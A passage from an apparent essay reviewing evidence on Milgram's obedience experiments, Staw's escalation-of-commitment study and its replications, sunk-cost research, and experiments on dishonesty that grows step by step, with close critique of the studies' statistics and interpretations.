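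The other standard objection is that participants were distressed. Uzelac and Yang write that Milgram's recordings and notes show people who were "far from emotionally detached". Participants also looked for ways to spare the learner, which they would not have done if they had lost sight of the consequences. According to *Shock Treatment*, they stressed the right answer, kept the shocks as short as possible, begged the experimenter to check on the learner, and tried to talk to him themselves.

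Grzyb and Dolinski's version of the theory can accommodate this, because they think participants knew they were doing serious harm and suffered for it, but felt unable to withdraw. That is believable, but it drops Milgram's claim that participants were absorbed in the task, which is what made his idea an explanation. Saying that people continued because they felt unable to stop mostly describes what happened.

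### Engaged followership

Haslam and Reicher think that Milgram's participants took a side rather than losing themselves in a task. On their account, participants heeded the experimenter if they identified with him as a representative of science, and heeded the learner if they identified with him as another member of the public. They find a parallel in recent historical work on Eichmann, which shows him pursuing his victims with zeal and initiative.

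Critics of the view that participants were obeying orders find their best evidence in the prods, the experimenter's scripted replies to participants who hesitated. "Please continue" is a request, the next two prods appeal to the needs of the experiment, and only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is plainly an order. If people obey because an authority commands them, the order should work best, but participants nearly always refused to continue when Milgram's experimenter used it, and in Burger's study they always refused. In the *Shock Treatment* restaging, nine of the ten actors who heard the last prod quit at once. Several objected, as Milgram's participants had, that they did have a choice.

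*Shock Treatment* acknowledges that the fourth prod, an order, might fail whatever its wording, because only people who have resisted three prods hear it. Researchers dealt with this by giving different participants different prods, and the order again worked worst. This experiment had the best design for comparing prods, but its task was to attach negative adjectives to pictures of social groups. Grzyb and Dolinski object that its participants worked online, harmed nobody and faced no real pressure. It therefore involved less real obedience than the other experiments.

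Grzyb and Dolinski also argue that the failure of the last prod is compatible with the agentic state. A polite request from someone in charge can sound like a command. They say participants balked at "no other choice" because the experimenter had promised them that they could leave at any time. This explanation fits Burger's study and the Polish ones, where researchers repeated that promise, but it fits Milgram's laboratory badly because his participants heard no such explicit promise.

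David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University, listened to 140 of Milgram's sessions and heard almost no attempt by the experimenter to inspire participants or to bully them. When the experimenter did argue, according to the essay in Medical Xpress (2021), participants tended to leave immediately. Kaposi, in *Please continue*, adds that they quit as soon as they found him rude, but were "astonishingly vulnerable" to his smallest remarks. This supports Haslam and Reicher on the weakness of orders but is awkward for their view of what works. Arguments about the value of the research should have rallied people who identified with science, and they seem to have driven them out. (Here too, the experimenter argued mostly with people who were already on their way.)

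Kaposi's description of the experimenter as mild is also hard to reconcile with the recording in which Perry heard him urge a woman to continue 26 times. Their recordings probably overlap, since one of Kaposi's examples is a woman who has just given 405 volts. Both may be right, because even polite requests can wear a person down when repeated 26 times.

Haslam and Reicher's other main evidence is the positive feedback that participants sent back with Milgram's questionnaires, now in the Yale archive. In 2015 they and their colleagues concluded that participants were "happy to have been of service". But The Psychologist notes that the debriefing had already influenced their answers. *Shock Treatment* itself says that Milgram reconciled participants to what they had done by convincing them that causing suffering for scientific progress was acceptable. Milgram's debriefing therefore probably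 produced some of the enthusiasm for science in the archive.

### Did participants care about the science?

The interviews held straight after the sessions don't have this problem, and fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants in them mentioned the importance of the experiment. Haslam and Reicher accept that few participants claimed to have acted out of commitment to science or the experimenter, but deny that this contradicts their account. The title of their reply, *A truth that does not always speak its name*, suggests one reason, which is that people may act on a commitment without mentioning it. They also see the trust that participants expressed in the experimenter as support for their account. Hollander and Turowetz (2018) called the reply thoughtful and described engaged followership as the most important current explanation, but remained dissatisfied with that explanation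 in its present form.

Their dissatisfaction seems justified. People can trust a surgeon, a pilot or a bank without sharing their goals. If trust and silence about science both count as identification, almost any interview would fit the theory.

Haslam, Reicher and a colleague have also tried to measure identification more directly. They gave social psychologists and first-year psychology students descriptions of Milgram's conditions and asked how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience had been higher in conditions that raters associated with the experimenter and lower in those they associated with the learner. But the raters knew that the study concerned Milgram. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, add that the raters first learned, as a reference point, that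 identification with the experimenter in the original study had been high. Grzyb and Dolinski found a further problem in the ratings. The experts thought that participants in the heart-condition version would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet 65% obeyed.

The actors in *Shock Treatment* rated their own identification after playing the scene. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks (a correlation of 0.56). Taken separately, identification with the learner predicted weaker shocks (−0.59), while identification with the experimenter was only weakly linked to stronger ones (0.36), and with 14 people that link could be chance. If anything, this suggests that feeling for the victim did more to make people stop than feeling for science did to make them continue.

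Le and Caspar ran the most direct test so far with real shocks. They recruited 70 people in Ghent, in pairs of strangers who swapped roles halfway through. The person giving shocks watched the other's hand twitch on a video screen and heard 96 orders through headphones, 64 to give a shock and the rest to withhold one. Nobody gained or lost money by obeying. Participants refused to shock on 22.4% of trials on average, though some never refused and others refused on most. Afterwards they answered 14 questions about the experimenter, such as whether they felt strong ties with her, and the researchers split them at the median into high and low groups.

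The two groups refused almost equally often. They differed by 0.07 of a standard deviation, and the Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about five to one. This counts against engaged followership, which predicts that people who identify more should obey more. So does the Polish experiment in which a marketing test drew as much obedience as a scientific study. However, *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience findings* (Dolan, 2024) describes studies in which the perceived status of a scientific discipline influenced people's willingness to obey.

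The Ghent study is limited evidence against Haslam and Reicher's theory, though, for three reasons. The low-identification group still averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale, so Le and Caspar compared moderate with strong identification. They chose their sample size to detect a very large effect, and the true gap in refusals could be as much as about 12 percentage points. The victim had also agreed to the shocks and never asked to stop, so participants didn't face the choice the theory is about, between two people pleading with them.

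In the same experiment, obeying an order reduced participants' sense of agency only when the order was to hurt someone. They underestimated the delay before the beep by about 77 milliseconds when they obeyed an order to shock, about 100 when they obeyed an order not to shock, and about 108 when they refused an order to shock. People may distance themselves from an act because it is harmful, rather than because they have become somebody's instrument, as in Milgram's agentic state.

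Responsibility ratings give the agentic state a little more support. Participants who felt more responsible refused more often, but Le and Caspar asked about responsibility only once, after the last trial, and the simple correlation was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On average, participants rated their own responsibility at 71 out of 100, although they had obeyed about three quarters of the orders.

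### Resisting without refusing

Both theories describe an obedient participant as someone who has in some sense taken the experimenter's side. Recordings of the sessions make this harder to believe. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light* (Dolan, 2016) describes how Matthew Hollander applied conversation analysis to 117 of Milgram's sessions. Conversation analysts use detailed transcripts that record pauses, overlaps and emphasis to study what each speaker does in each turn and how the other person responds. Hollander found that participants who went to 450 volts had also resisted, and that they differed from the others largely in that their resistance did not end in a refusal.

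The obedience rate counts a man who protests throughout and finishes the same as one who never hesitates. But Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's sessions in which the people most likely to quit were those who had already needed prods to continue. Hollander and Turowetz, in *Morality in the Making of Sense and Self*, extend the approach to the interviews after the sessions. They argue that obedient participants treated a bewildering situation as normal. This explanation is compatible with protest, since a person can complain about something he still thinks is basically in order.

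Much of the resistance stopped short of refusal, and one suggested reason is that people were afraid of making a scene. Milgram noticed that participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off to the experimenter's face. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, an average of 11% of participants finished in the conditions where they could stop without a direct clash, compared with 55% where they couldn't. But the conditions that let participants avoid a clash presumably also lacked an experimenter standing there giving orders, so the orders could equally explain the difference.

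Fear of making a scene explains well why participants tended to refuse when the experimenter told them they had no choice. As long as he is polite, refusing him feels rude. Once he says they have no choice, he has been rude first, and they can leave with a good conscience.

### The collapse of the memory test

If participants were devoted to science or faithful instruments of the experimenter, they should at least have carried out the experiment properly. Kaposi and his colleague David Sumeghy checked whether they did. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pair took recordings from four conditions close to Milgram's standard procedure, discarded those with missing data or technical faults, and kept 136 complete sessions.

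For each shock, the teacher had to complete five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch, and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a participant skipped a step or performed it in a way that made the memory test pointless. The most common violation in obedient sessions was reading the next question while the learner was screaming. The learner couldn't have heard the question, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock.

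No obedient participant followed the procedure from beginning to end. On average, 48.4% of their sequences contained at least one violation. They always pressed the switch, but they neglected the steps that gave the shock a purpose. Participants who eventually refused had violations in 30.6% of their sequences before they quit, and several had none.

Violations were rare at first, while the learner was fairly quiet. They rose sharply as his protests grew, and stayed high from when he fell silent near the end until the last shock.

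Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the sessions lost their scientific purpose, leaving violence that served nothing. They hold the experimenter partly responsible because he rarely corrected a mistake or paused the session. They read his silence as a kind of coercion, since the stated rules no longer applied but he still expected participants to give the shocks. If so, the participants were not willingly following anyone.

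The comparison between obedient and disobedient participants is less fair than it looks, because the obedient ones gave all 30 shocks, including the late ones where violations were common, while the others stopped earlier. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted only the part of each disobedient session in which the participant was still giving shocks, so that refusing would not itself count as a violation. If, hypothetically, everyone broke the rules in 20% of sequences during the first ten shocks and in 62.5% after that, a participant who finished would have an overall rate of 48%, and one who quit after 13 shocks would have a rate of 30%. These rates are very close to the real ones, even though the example assumes no difference between the two groups at any given shock.

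The flawless records have the same weakness. Someone with a 20% chance of a violation at each shock would complete ten shocks without one about once in nine tries, but would complete thirty shocks without one only about once in 800.

A fair test would compare both groups over the same switches, such as those up to 135 volts, before the learner demands to leave. If the people who later finished were already breaking more rules, that would be good evidence that carelessness about the rules comes before obedience, or at least goes with it. Petrova reports that violations were low in both groups during the quiet early phase, so the difference there was probably not large. The 18-point gap might reflect only the greater disorder in long sessions than in short ones.

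The finding about obedient participants does not depend on a comparison group, and it is more damaging to the older theories. Engaged followers of science would be unlikely to read questions while the learner was screaming too loudly to hear them. The agentic state explains this slightly better, because participants who saw themselves as the experimenter's instruments might attend only to what he enforced, which was the shocks. But Kaposi and Sumeghy concede that they can't tell participants' motives from the tapes. Participants may have rushed because they panicked or wanted the session to end, or they may have forgotten steps. Once the learner stopped answering, his memory could no longer be tested, so the violations in the last phase may reflect common sense more than moral collapse.

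The recordings also do not show that the experimenter's silence made people continue, since he was presumably just as silent with those who eventually refused. To find out whether it did, someone would have to compare sessions in which he corrected mistakes with sessions in which he let them pass.

### A slide or a choice?

Some explanations imply that people drift to 450 volts, and others that they decide at particular moments whether to continue. The table shows what each explanation implies, though the researchers have rarely framed their explanations this way.

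| Explanation | Role of the small steps | When people should quit |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | None needed once a person accepts the authority | When the authority leaves, or a second one contradicts it |
| Engaged followership | None needed | When the learner's claim grows stronger, or the experimenter stops treating the participant as a partner |
| Fear of a scene | Important, because each extra shock seems less bad than a confrontation | When a single step is bad enough, or the experimenter rude enough, to justify one |
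| Treating the situation as normal | Helpful, because small changes are easier to explain away | When something happens that nobody could explain away |
| Collapse of the memory test | Disorder builds up during the session | At no particular point |

Refusals cluster at two moments, when the learner first demands to be released and when the experimenter claims that the participant has no choice. Both statements change what continuing would mean. Engaged followership predicts refusals at both moments, and fear of making a scene predicts those at the second especially well. The agentic state theory does not easily explain refusals at the learner's demand, because a person who attends only to the authority should not care much what the victim says.

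The violations in Kaposi and Sumeghy's record look more like a reaction to events than a result of earlier lapses. Participants went from small lapses to a general breakdown, which at first looks like the best evidence for a slide, but the lapses multiplied when the learner's protests grew louder. The only hint that earlier lapses led to later ones is that the violations didn't fall again when the protests stopped.

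Comparing gradual with abrupt shocks could test both Gilbert's account of the graded shocks and the idea that participants continued because they feared making a scene. If they feared a scene, someone told to give 450 volts for the first wrong answer should refuse far more often than someone asked to add 15 volts, because they would have to weigh all the harm at once against a moment of embarrassment. Doliński and Grzyb's comparison, which ended at 150 volts, found no clear evidence that small steps increase obedience. That counts a little against fear of a scene, but the harm at 150 volts may be too small to make a scene seem worthwhile.

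## Do people put more into a failing course of action they chose themselves?

In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment on business investment, some participants saw the results of a decision they had made, while others saw the same results after taking over from somebody else. Milgram's experiment had no such group of well-informed newcomers. Staw expected people whose own decision had gone badly to invest more than newcomers would, because pulling out would mean admitting a mistake. Psychologists call this self-justification, and Milgram used much the same idea to explain why one shock led to the next.

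### A company with two divisions

Staw gave 240 business students at the University of Illinois the case of a company with falling earnings. Its directors wanted to put an extra $10 million into product development in either the consumer or the industrial division. Some students played the financial officer and chose which division would get the money. Others read that a different officer had already chosen.

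The case next moved forward five years. Some students saw figures showing that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and the rest saw the reverse. All of them then split another $20 million between the divisions, and Staw recorded how much went to the one that had received the first $10 million. Students who had made the first choice and students who had inherited it saw the same figures, so the company's prospects can't explain a difference in how they split the money.

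Students who had chosen the division themselves and then got bad news gave it an average of $13.07 million, nearly two thirds of the new money. The other three groups gave between $8.35 million and $9.43 million.

In Staw's data, students who had chosen their division gave it more than students who had inherited the choice, by $3.64 million after bad news and $0.83 million after good news. Bad news thus widened the gap by about $2.8 million, and this interaction is the important result. Self-justification predicts it, because people have something to justify only after bad news. An equal gap after good and bad news could simply mean that people like what they pick. With about 60 students in each group, the true widening could plausibly be anywhere from about $0.5 million to $5 million.

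### Two close replications

Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers published their replication in Economics and Business Review (2021). They translated Staw's case into Polish and recruited 425 people through word of mouth, social media and a paid online panel. They excluded everyone who had rushed through the survey or taken implausibly long, which left 365 people, about 1.5 times as many as in the original.

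Whether participants had made the first choice had no detectable effect on the second (p = 0.83), and it did not detectably interact with whether the news was good or bad (p = 0.70). The sample was probably large enough to detect a responsibility effect about half the size of Staw's. Participants did give more to a division after good news than after bad. Białek and colleagues describe this as consistent with Staw, but his participants gave more after bad news.

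Nandita Dhanda, Ignazio Ziano and colleagues ran the preregistered replication in November 2018 and published it in 2025 as *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. They used Staw's materials with 400 people from Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. The table shows how many millions of dollars, out of 20, each group gave to the division that had received the first investment.

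| Group | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the division, then got bad news | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| Inherited the choice, then got bad news | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Chose the division, then got good news | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Inherited the choice, then got good news | 8.35 | 9.02 |

Dhanda and colleagues report partial support for Staw. The two experiments agree on one point, that people gave more to a division they had chosen. The difference was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.49 in the original.

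The news had about as large an effect as in 1976, but in the opposite direction, with participants giving more money after good news. Making the original choice also mattered more after good news (a gap of $2.47 million) than after bad news ($1.42 million), the reverse of what self-justification predicts. The difference between those gaps could easily be chance, since an interaction has twice the margin of error of a simple effect. By a rough calculation from the published averages, bad news might have narrowed the gap by up to $3 million or widened it by up to about $0.9 million. In Staw's study it widened the gap by $2.8 million, well outside that range.

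The $8.41 million in the top row is also less than half of the $20 million, so these participants were moving money away from the failing division they had chosen, but more slowly than people who had inherited it. This is a weaker finding than Staw's, in which students gave most of the new money to the losing division.

It isn't clear why participants gave more money after bad news in 1976 but less later. The case doesn't include the return on an extra million in either division, so participants had to guess. A business student might reason that the ailing division needs the help, and an online participant might just fund the division that is doing better, but nobody has tested this.

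The two replications' results on responsibility also differ by more than chance readily explains. Staw asked the students who made the first choice themselves to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this out because writing about a choice makes people remember it better, which would muddy the comparison. That is a fair reason, but writing down one's reasons may be part of what commits a person to a choice. Białek and colleagues also did not check that participants had understood the case, and inattentive answers would shrink any effect. Few participants seem to have been indifferent, though, as only 11% took the easy option of splitting the money equally.

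### Looser tests

Other researchers have tested the idea without copying Staw's procedure. Białek and colleagues list three earlier studies. A 1994 study found escalation in simulated management decisions, a 1993 marketing version did not, and a 2017 study found it among German but not Chinese participants. Dhanda and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment in which people had escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision and could expect to regret the outcome. In the repeat, neither factor increased escalation.

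Economists have also studied this question, usually with real payments and no deception. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, separated bad news about an investment from an actual financial loss, which Staw's case had combined. Participants' reactions to bad news depended on whether it came with a loss and whether they had made the investment themselves. This supports Staw's view that responsibility matters, but it also suggests that bad news alone may not be enough to change what people do.

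If responsibility drives escalation, an organisation should be able to reduce escalation by handing the second decision to someone else. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested this in two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* FORRT records the outcome as mixed because the first experiment gave no evidence of "temporal stability", which presumably means that the benefit of a new decision maker may not last. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for having different people make the two decisions. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied commercial lending in *Banking on Commitment* and found that changing the decision maker and monitoring more closely both reduced escalation, although both had side effects.

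Holding people accountable for their decisions, a related remedy, has done worse in replication. *Deescalation strategies*, a 1992 paper that Staw co-wrote, compared it with other ways of reducing commitment to losing projects. In 2021, researchers repeated the accountability part, keeping as close to the original materials as they could, and didn't find the effects. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability, and FORRT lists the two experiments together as a failed replication.

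### Justifying a choice or just preferring it

In Staw's design, people who make the first choice fund the division they think is better, while about half of those who inherit the choice would have picked the other one. When bad news arrives, both groups may still give some weight to their initial opinions. The choosers would then put more money into the original division than the inheritors, even if none of them felt any need to justify themselves.

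Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, proposed this preference-based reading of the responsibility effect. It fits the 2025 replication better than self-justification does, because a preference for one division should show up after good news as well as bad. It also needs no special psychology, since someone who has studied a case and come to a view shouldn't abandon it completely at the first contrary evidence.

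Preference doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, however. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes experiments in which participants first stated their preferences, and then either they or a computer made the initial investment decision. The computer chose either at random or by picking the option with the highest expected value. Participants were more likely to keep investing after their own decisions, even when the researchers took their preferences into account, and even compared with trials where participants knew the computer had made the best possible first choice.

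Unlike Staw's case, that task had a right answer, and participants' decisions were further from it, with a lower expected value, when they had made the first choice themselves. Along with the 2025 result, this makes a modest responsibility effect fairly believable. Staw's larger claim, that responsibility matters most when things go wrong, has much less support.

### Money already spent

Many summaries support Staw with evidence about sunk costs, which are costs one can't recover. Standard economics holds that they should not affect a decision, because they will be the same whatever one does next. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to let them influence the decision anyway, for instance by going to a play one no longer wants to see because the ticket was expensive.

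Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 100 effect sizes and found an average of 0.50 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who has spent a lot is keener to continue than about 69% of those who have spent little or nothing. The average was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as the ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into a project. The difference could be due to chance.

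This average measures a different effect from the one Staw tested, although it is often read as support for him. Staw varied who had made the earlier decision, whereas the sunk-cost studies vary how much money has already been spent. The company had spent $10 million in all four of his groups, so sunk costs can't explain why some students gave more than others. There could be a large sunk-cost effect and no responsibility effect. Roth and colleagues recorded whether participants were responsible for the earlier spending, but responsibility isn't among the features in their final analysis.

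For decisions about continuing a project, the effects also vary between studies far more than sampling error can explain, even after Roth and colleagues adjust for features such as the participants' age and background. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 0.8 around an average of 0.43. If the true effects follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten of them would be below zero, meaning that people in those settings were less willing to continue after spending more. It is therefore unsurprising when a replication finds no effect, and the average across studies is a poor prediction for any single study.

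Missing results are a further problem. Roth and colleagues checked for publication bias by calculating how many unpublished studies with no effect it would take to pull the average down to 0.2, and got 148. This calculation doesn't test whether studies are missing, and it assumes that the missing ones average exactly zero, when some may have found the opposite effect. Roth and colleagues also had to leave out 11 of their 111 samples because the publications lacked the necessary numbers. They excluded the 1993 marketing experiment, which had found no escalation, for this kind of reason. Researchers often report null results in less detail than positive ones, so exclusions like these may push the average up.

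The Many Labs project, published in 2014, avoided this problem by running the same short experiments with 36 groups of participants and reporting every result. In its sunk-cost test, people imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for it were more determined to go than those who imagined getting it free, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. So the effect is real for this type of decision, but only about half as large as the 0.58 that Roth and colleagues found for it.

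People's tendency to stick with something because of what they have already spent on it may be easiest to find in imagined choices. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which the same participants showed this tendency in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse when researchers measured their behavior. In a treasure-hunting computer game described by Roth and colleagues, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when they decided whether to keep digging there. A large field experiment in Zambia found that households that had paid more for a water purifier didn't use it more. Bogdanov (2026) recounts that direct replications also failed to confirm that people favor an option because they have put more mental work into it.

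A meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled research on the many proposed causes of escalation, including personal responsibility, and compared the theories behind them. It predates all the close replications of Staw. It is useful for comparing explanations within the older literature, but it can't show how many of the older findings would hold up if researchers repeated the experiments with larger samples and plans fixed in advance. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of more than 160 studies that found strong evidence linking escalation to money and time already spent. That evidence again concerns what people had spent, not whether they had made the original decision themselves.

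### When continuing makes sense

Calling this a bias assumes that stopping was the right decision, which isn't always true. Suppose a company has spent $9 million on a machine that will earn $3 million when finished, and finishing it costs another $1 million. The project will lose money overall, but the company should complete it, because spending $1 million more will bring in $3 million. If finishing cost $4 million, it should stop. The $9 million is irrelevant in both cases, yet an outsider who saw only the poor results and the new spending might call the decision to finish escalation.

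Bad news can also be ambiguous. Northcraft (1984) notes that a manager may treat it as a reason to redirect effort within a project or as a temporary setback to endure. Either response could be right. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who ran two experiments with innovation managers, distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one too early. Staw counted only the first kind of mistake, since he was measuring money that stayed with a failing investment.

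People may also continue because others think better of them for it. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who judged decision makers in three kinds of situation. They rated those who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who didn't. Without an earlier investment, the ratings went the other way. The pattern held with real money at stake, and perceived competence seemed to explain it.

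A manager who knows this has a good selfish reason to continue, even without self-deception, though the company may lose money. Reputation might also help explain the uneven replications. Staw's students had to explain their choice in writing to a researcher, whereas the Polish participants moved a slider on a screen and explained nothing. But the experiments on reputation measured how observers react, so they don't show that decision-makers continue to protect their reputation.

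A simpler motive is dislike of waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reports replications of three 1996 studies, two of which succeeded. In one of the successful replications, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. Someone who dislikes waste would be reluctant to drop a project no matter who started it, so this motive could produce a sunk-cost effect without a responsibility effect.

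### From bad investments to broken rules

In Staw's experiment, students could divide imaginary money however they liked, and their choices harmed no one. Giving $13 million to a declining division was at worst a poor investment. Using the result to explain misconduct, whether by managers or by the language models that researchers have since given investment tasks, means assuming that the pressure to defend a poor decision also leads people to do things they know are prohibited. People might well refuse to go that far, since covering up a bad investment can be a crime, which is worse than the embarrassment of admitting to it.

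Escalation experiments also resemble a slide by small steps less than their name suggests. Staw's participants made two decisions at most, and the second sum was twice the first. *The Reciprocal Relationships* notes that most later research looked at a single decision to escalate, even though managers often face a series. Staw and a colleague did study a series in 1977. As Roth and colleagues describe it, participants put in significantly more at the third decision than at the second, but the amounts varied over time rather than climbing steadily.

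Staw's effect fits Milgram's experiment imperfectly because it concerns people who made the first decision themselves. Milgram's participants had volunteered, but the experimenter set each new shock level, so they look more like the students who inherited someone else's choice. Milgram's own explanations also conflict. A participant who continues in order to justify the earlier shocks must feel responsible for them, but a participant in the agentic state does not.

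The bank study by McNamara and colleagues comes closest to misconduct. When the bank had measures in place to intervene, some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk rating, which the researchers call "intervention avoidance", and committed further to those borrowers. Knowingly keeping a rating too high is worse than making a poor investment, because the bank relies on the rating to decide which loans need attention. But these were ordinary lending decisions, not an experiment, and a lender who resisted a downgrade may sincerely have believed that the borrower would recover.

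## Does small dishonesty lead to larger dishonesty?

Experiments on cheating show what people believe more clearly than the bank study did. Participants earn more by giving answers they have good reason to think are false, so researchers can watch people do something they know is dishonest. The sums are small, but these experiments come closer to incremental wrongdoing than any other laboratory work.

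People who speak of a slippery slope usually make two claims. The first is that dishonesty grows with repetition, so that someone's fiftieth lie is larger than their first. The second is that a gradual path leads to worse acts than a sudden opportunity would. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, which has to be tested by comparing gradual and sudden opportunities to be dishonest.

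### Lies about pennies

Garrett and colleagues recruited people at University College London for a two-player game. Each participant met a partner, who was played by an actor. Participants looked at photographs of glass jars holding between 1,500 and 3,500 one-penny coins and told the partner how much money they thought was in each. The partner had a poorer picture and needed the advice to make a guess. The analysis covered 55 people, 25 of whom played inside a brain scanner.

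The researchers varied who profited from bad advice. In one block of 60 rounds, the participant earned more and the partner less if the partner guessed too high. In another block, both earned more, and in a third, the partner gained at the participant's expense. Participants believed that the partner didn't know how these payoffs worked. In a further block, accurate advice paid best for both players, so each participant's advice showed how much money they really thought was in each jar. This let the researchers measure every lie in pounds without telling anyone to lie or asking anyone to confess.

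Participants exaggerated by £7.11 on average when exaggerating helped them and hurt the partner, and by £12.84 when it helped both. When it cost them money, they gave nearly accurate advice. Their lies grew over the 60 rounds in the two blocks where they stood to gain, but not in the block where they stood to lose. Engelmann and Fehr (2016) call the increase "small but gradual" in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary in the same journal.

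If individual trends followed a bell curve, the published statistics imply that roughly two thirds of participants lied more as the block went on when lying hurt the partner, and the other third stayed level or lied less. The average lie across all participants rose steadily (a correlation of 0.66 with the round number), but averaging 55 people removes most of the noise, so few individuals' lies will have grown that steadily. Even at the end, participants' lies were well below the largest the task allowed.

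### Practice, boredom or habit

Dishonesty may have grown over the 60 rounds because participants, who saw each jar twice per block, became tired, careless or inclined to give higher numbers. Garrett and colleagues ran a second experiment with 25 people to address this. Bad advice helped either the participant or the partner and had no effect on the other. The profitable lie was an overestimate in half the blocks and an underestimate in the other half. Participants were similarly dishonest at first whoever benefited, but their lies grew only when they themselves gained, whether they were overestimating or underestimating. Tiredness or a drift towards higher numbers would not produce that pattern.

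The second experiment doesn't rule out every kind of learning. Participants can't have worked out the payments from their results, because they got no feedback and a quiz before each block checked that they understood the rules. But someone who lied for ten rounds and saw no reaction would have better reason to think that lying was safe, and would act on this mainly where he stood to gain. If that is what happened, the lies grew because the risk seemed to shrink, not because anyone's conscience weakened. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants at the start that nobody would ever question their advice. If that half lied as much in the first round as the others did in the last, learning would be the better explanation.

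Getting used to the money is a less likely cause. The reward at stake varied from round to round, and participants knew they would be paid for only one round, drawn at random at the end. Suspicion doesn't seem to have mattered much either. In the debriefing, 45% of participants guessed the study was about dishonesty or trust, but they behaved like the rest, and none guessed it was about growing dishonesty.

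### The signal in the amygdala

The study became famous for its brain scans. The amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain, responds to emotionally charged events. Garrett and colleagues used a database of 11,406 imaging studies to choose in advance the areas most closely associated with emotion, which lay mostly in the amygdala. Among the 25 people scanned, a lie of a given size was accompanied by less activity in these areas if it came later in the block. When activity per pound of lying fell from one round to the next, the participant's next lie tended to be larger. The researchers found neither pattern when lying cost participants money.

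They suggest that lying feels less uncomfortable with repetition, so people do more of it. They acknowledge that it is speculative to infer an emotion from activity in a brain region, since the amygdala also responds to pleasant events. To support their interpretation, they report that the nucleus accumbens, a region more closely tied to reward, didn't show the same change. Engelmann and Fehr would like more direct evidence, such as measures of bodily arousal during the task and questions about whether participants noticed their standards slipping.

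The statistics are also fragile, with p-values of 0.027 and 0.021 from 25 people. Even if the true effects were as large as measured, a repeat of the same size would fail to reach significance at least a third of the time. The current lie is used in both measures being correlated, as the divisor in the brain measure and as the starting point for the next lie's growth. This overlap can create a correlation where no real relationship exists. The researchers reran the analysis 1,000 times with one person's brain data matched to another person's lies, and more than 95% of those runs did not produce the result, so the overlap alone probably doesn't explain it. The finding that lying grew doesn't depend on the brain data, which concern only the mechanism.

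### Cheating without a break

In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), Reeck and Ariely looked for people who ended up cheating at every opportunity. They ran three new experiments and three reanalyses of data that other teams had published. Ariely also co-authored the penny-jar study.

The new experiments used a task in which dots appear for a second on either side of a line and participants say which side had more. In the first, 36 students did 100 practice rounds and then 100 for money. They earned 5 cents whenever they answered "right" and half a cent whenever they answered "left", whichever side had more dots. In a separate test of the instructions, all 29 people had understood that the task was to answer correctly, and had rated chasing the higher pay as very dishonest.

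When there were more dots on the left, students answered "right" 9% of the time in practice rounds and 51% of the time when playing for money. In some rounds, the false answer paid more than the true one. Reeck and Ariely call students continuous cheaters if they gave the profitable answer without exception in at least the last tenth of these tempting rounds. By this definition, 19 of the 36 students became continuous cheaters, starting on average around round 41.

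A student can meet this definition without getting worse. Someone who cheated on 80% of tempting rounds throughout would have about a one in three chance of cheating on the last five in a row. Students in the first experiment do seem to have changed, since those who became continuous cheaters had cheated on only 29% of tempting rounds before becoming continuous cheaters, about as often as everyone else (23%). The second experiment, with 78 students, is less clear. Its 15 continuous cheaters had already been cheating on 47% of tempting rounds, against 18% for the others, and at least one cheated from the first round.

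Continuous cheaters also answered faster after the change, with response times falling from 0.66 seconds to 0.39 in the first experiment. Reeck and Ariely think the cheaters had stopped deliberating. But people get faster at most tasks with practice, and the rounds after the change came later. Someone who always presses the same key can also answer faster because they don't need to look at the dots.

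How many people reached this state depended heavily on the circumstances. The table combines the new experiments with the reanalyses.

| Situation | Continuous cheaters |
|---|---|
| Dots, first experiment | 53% |
| Dots, second experiment (no rounds with equal numbers of dots) | 19% |
| Dots, participants saw a running total of their earnings | 45% |
| Dots, participants saw a running count of their "left" and "right" answers | 10% |
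| Penny jars, lying helped the participant and hurt the partner | 52% |
| Penny jars, lying helped both | 72% |
| Penny jars, lying cost the participant money | 8% |
| Dots, after winning on a rigged slot machine four times | 26% |
| Dots, after losing on it four times | 66% |

The rows about the running total and the running count come from the same experiment, which assigned each of 79 people to one of the two displays. Seeing how lopsided their answers had become evidently discouraged participants from cheating. Continuous cheaters rated their own behavior as less ethical than other participants rated theirs, and they disapproved of continuous cheating in general as much as the others did. They had apparently not persuaded themselves that cheating was fine.

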